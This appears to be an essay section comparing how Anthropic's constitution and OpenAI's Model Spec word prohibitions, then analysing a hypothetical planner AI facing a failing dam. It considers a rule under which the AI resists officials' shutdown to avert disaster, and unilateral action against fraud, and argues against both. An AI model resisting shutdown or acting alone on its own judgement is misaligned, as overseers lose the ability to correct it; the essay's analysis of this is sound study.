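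### How developers word their prohibitions

The companies that train leading AI models have published rules for them, and the strictest rules are closer to ordinary side constraints than to the planner's prohibition.

Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude includes a short list of "hard constraints", such as never assisting with a bioweapons attack. Anthropic describes these as "restrictions on the actions Claude itself actively performs", not broader goals for Claude to promote. The bioweapons constraint forbids Claude to help with an attack but does not require it always to act to prevent one. The constitution also includes a version of the one-against-five problem. Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight, even to stop somebody else's much more dangerous bioweapons attack. Anthropic calls this implication unattractive and accepts it for the sake of predictability.

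Claude can also always comply with every hard constraint at once, because refusing breaks none of them. Refusal may still be a mistake, since Anthropic wants Claude to be helpful and warns that too much caution has serious downsides. The hard constraints rule out some options, and Claude is supposed to use judgement about the rest. This resembles Nozick's mixed theory, in which an agent pursues a goal within constraints, except that Anthropic wants Claude to weigh many values instead of maximizing one quantity.

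The constitution deals with risk by applying the constraints only when Claude knows that it would be doing something on the list or thinks it quite likely. Claude could therefore contribute to a pandemic unknowingly without violating a constraint. In less clear cases, it has to weigh the risk along with everything else. This avoids paralysis without a formula like Barrington's, but it leaves Claude to interpret "quite likely". When it published the constitution, Anthropic explained that firm rules make a model's behavior easier to predict and test, but that a model may apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

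OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described the highest-level rules as "mostly prohibitive" and told models to default to inaction if two of these rules conflicted. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that the company doesn't want its models to pursue this goal autonomously. Otherwise, a model could disobey people whenever it thought it knew better what was good for society.

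In a revision on October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, one of which is "Minimize harm". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI uses the phrase to mean both respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. The first part is a constraint, and the second requires the model to consider consequences but not to choose whatever scores best. Read literally, the phrase would give the same instruction as Meacham's theory.

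In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and found the red lines unchanged. He still regards the Spec as rules about how to act, in contrast to Claude's constitution, which emphasizes character. A new section requires models to support human oversight, correction and shutdown, and a new note forbids them to get around a restriction by delegating the act to somebody else. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in hard cases. This lack of guidance matters most for the second part of harm minimization, where the answer doesn't follow from boundaries.

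Neither company can assume that its models follow the rules as written. OpenAI released a set of test scenarios in March 2026 and reported that newer models complied with the Spec better than older ones, though part of the difference came from judging the older models by recent policies. It also warned that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A planner might learn to accept shutdown because its training never included a case in which it expected shutdown to leave residents 500,000 points worse off.

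### Disasters that a constraint permits

The case against the best-available rule can make a narrow side constraint look safer than it is. Suppose a dam above the region is going to fail. Future residents will have a welfare of 73 if someone reinforces it and 5 if nobody does. An AI that is forbidden only to harm people by its own acts is allowed to ignore the dam and work on the roads instead.

Developers probably wouldn't give the AI only a constraint. D'Alessandro points out that a moral AI must be able to evaluate almost any act it might take, since it could otherwise pass over a much better option that its principles don't cover. The AI therefore needs some concern for how people fare, which could lead it to reinforce the dam. But if constraints always override that concern, it won't help when the officials tell the AI to stop.

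The prohibition could apply only to very large differences, for example by forbidding the AI to allow anyone to end up more than 40 points below an available replacement. The AI would then be free to choose among the original four options, but it would have to save the dam. It could also accept shutdown in ordinary disagreements, including the one about the new town. But if the officials tried to switch it off before it had reinforced the dam, it would have to resist them.

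A rule like this makes the AI hardest to switch off when it believes people are about to make a terrible mistake. Sometimes it will be right, and accepting shutdown will lead to disaster. But a faulty AI could believe the same thing, and the officials may not be able to tell the difference. If they could reliably tell when the AI was right, they wouldn't need it to resist, because they could leave it running.

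Anthropic discusses a similar choice on a smaller scale, in which Claude finds evidence during a task that a company is committing a fraud that will harm thousands of people. Anthropic favors caution before acting alone, even though the case for intervening seems strong, because Claude often has little context, can't always check what it has seen and may not know that somebody is already investigating. The planner could likewise warn the officials about the dam, show them its evidence and refuse to certify a plan that ignored the danger, without resisting shutdown. The future residents would then depend on the officials to take the warning seriously.
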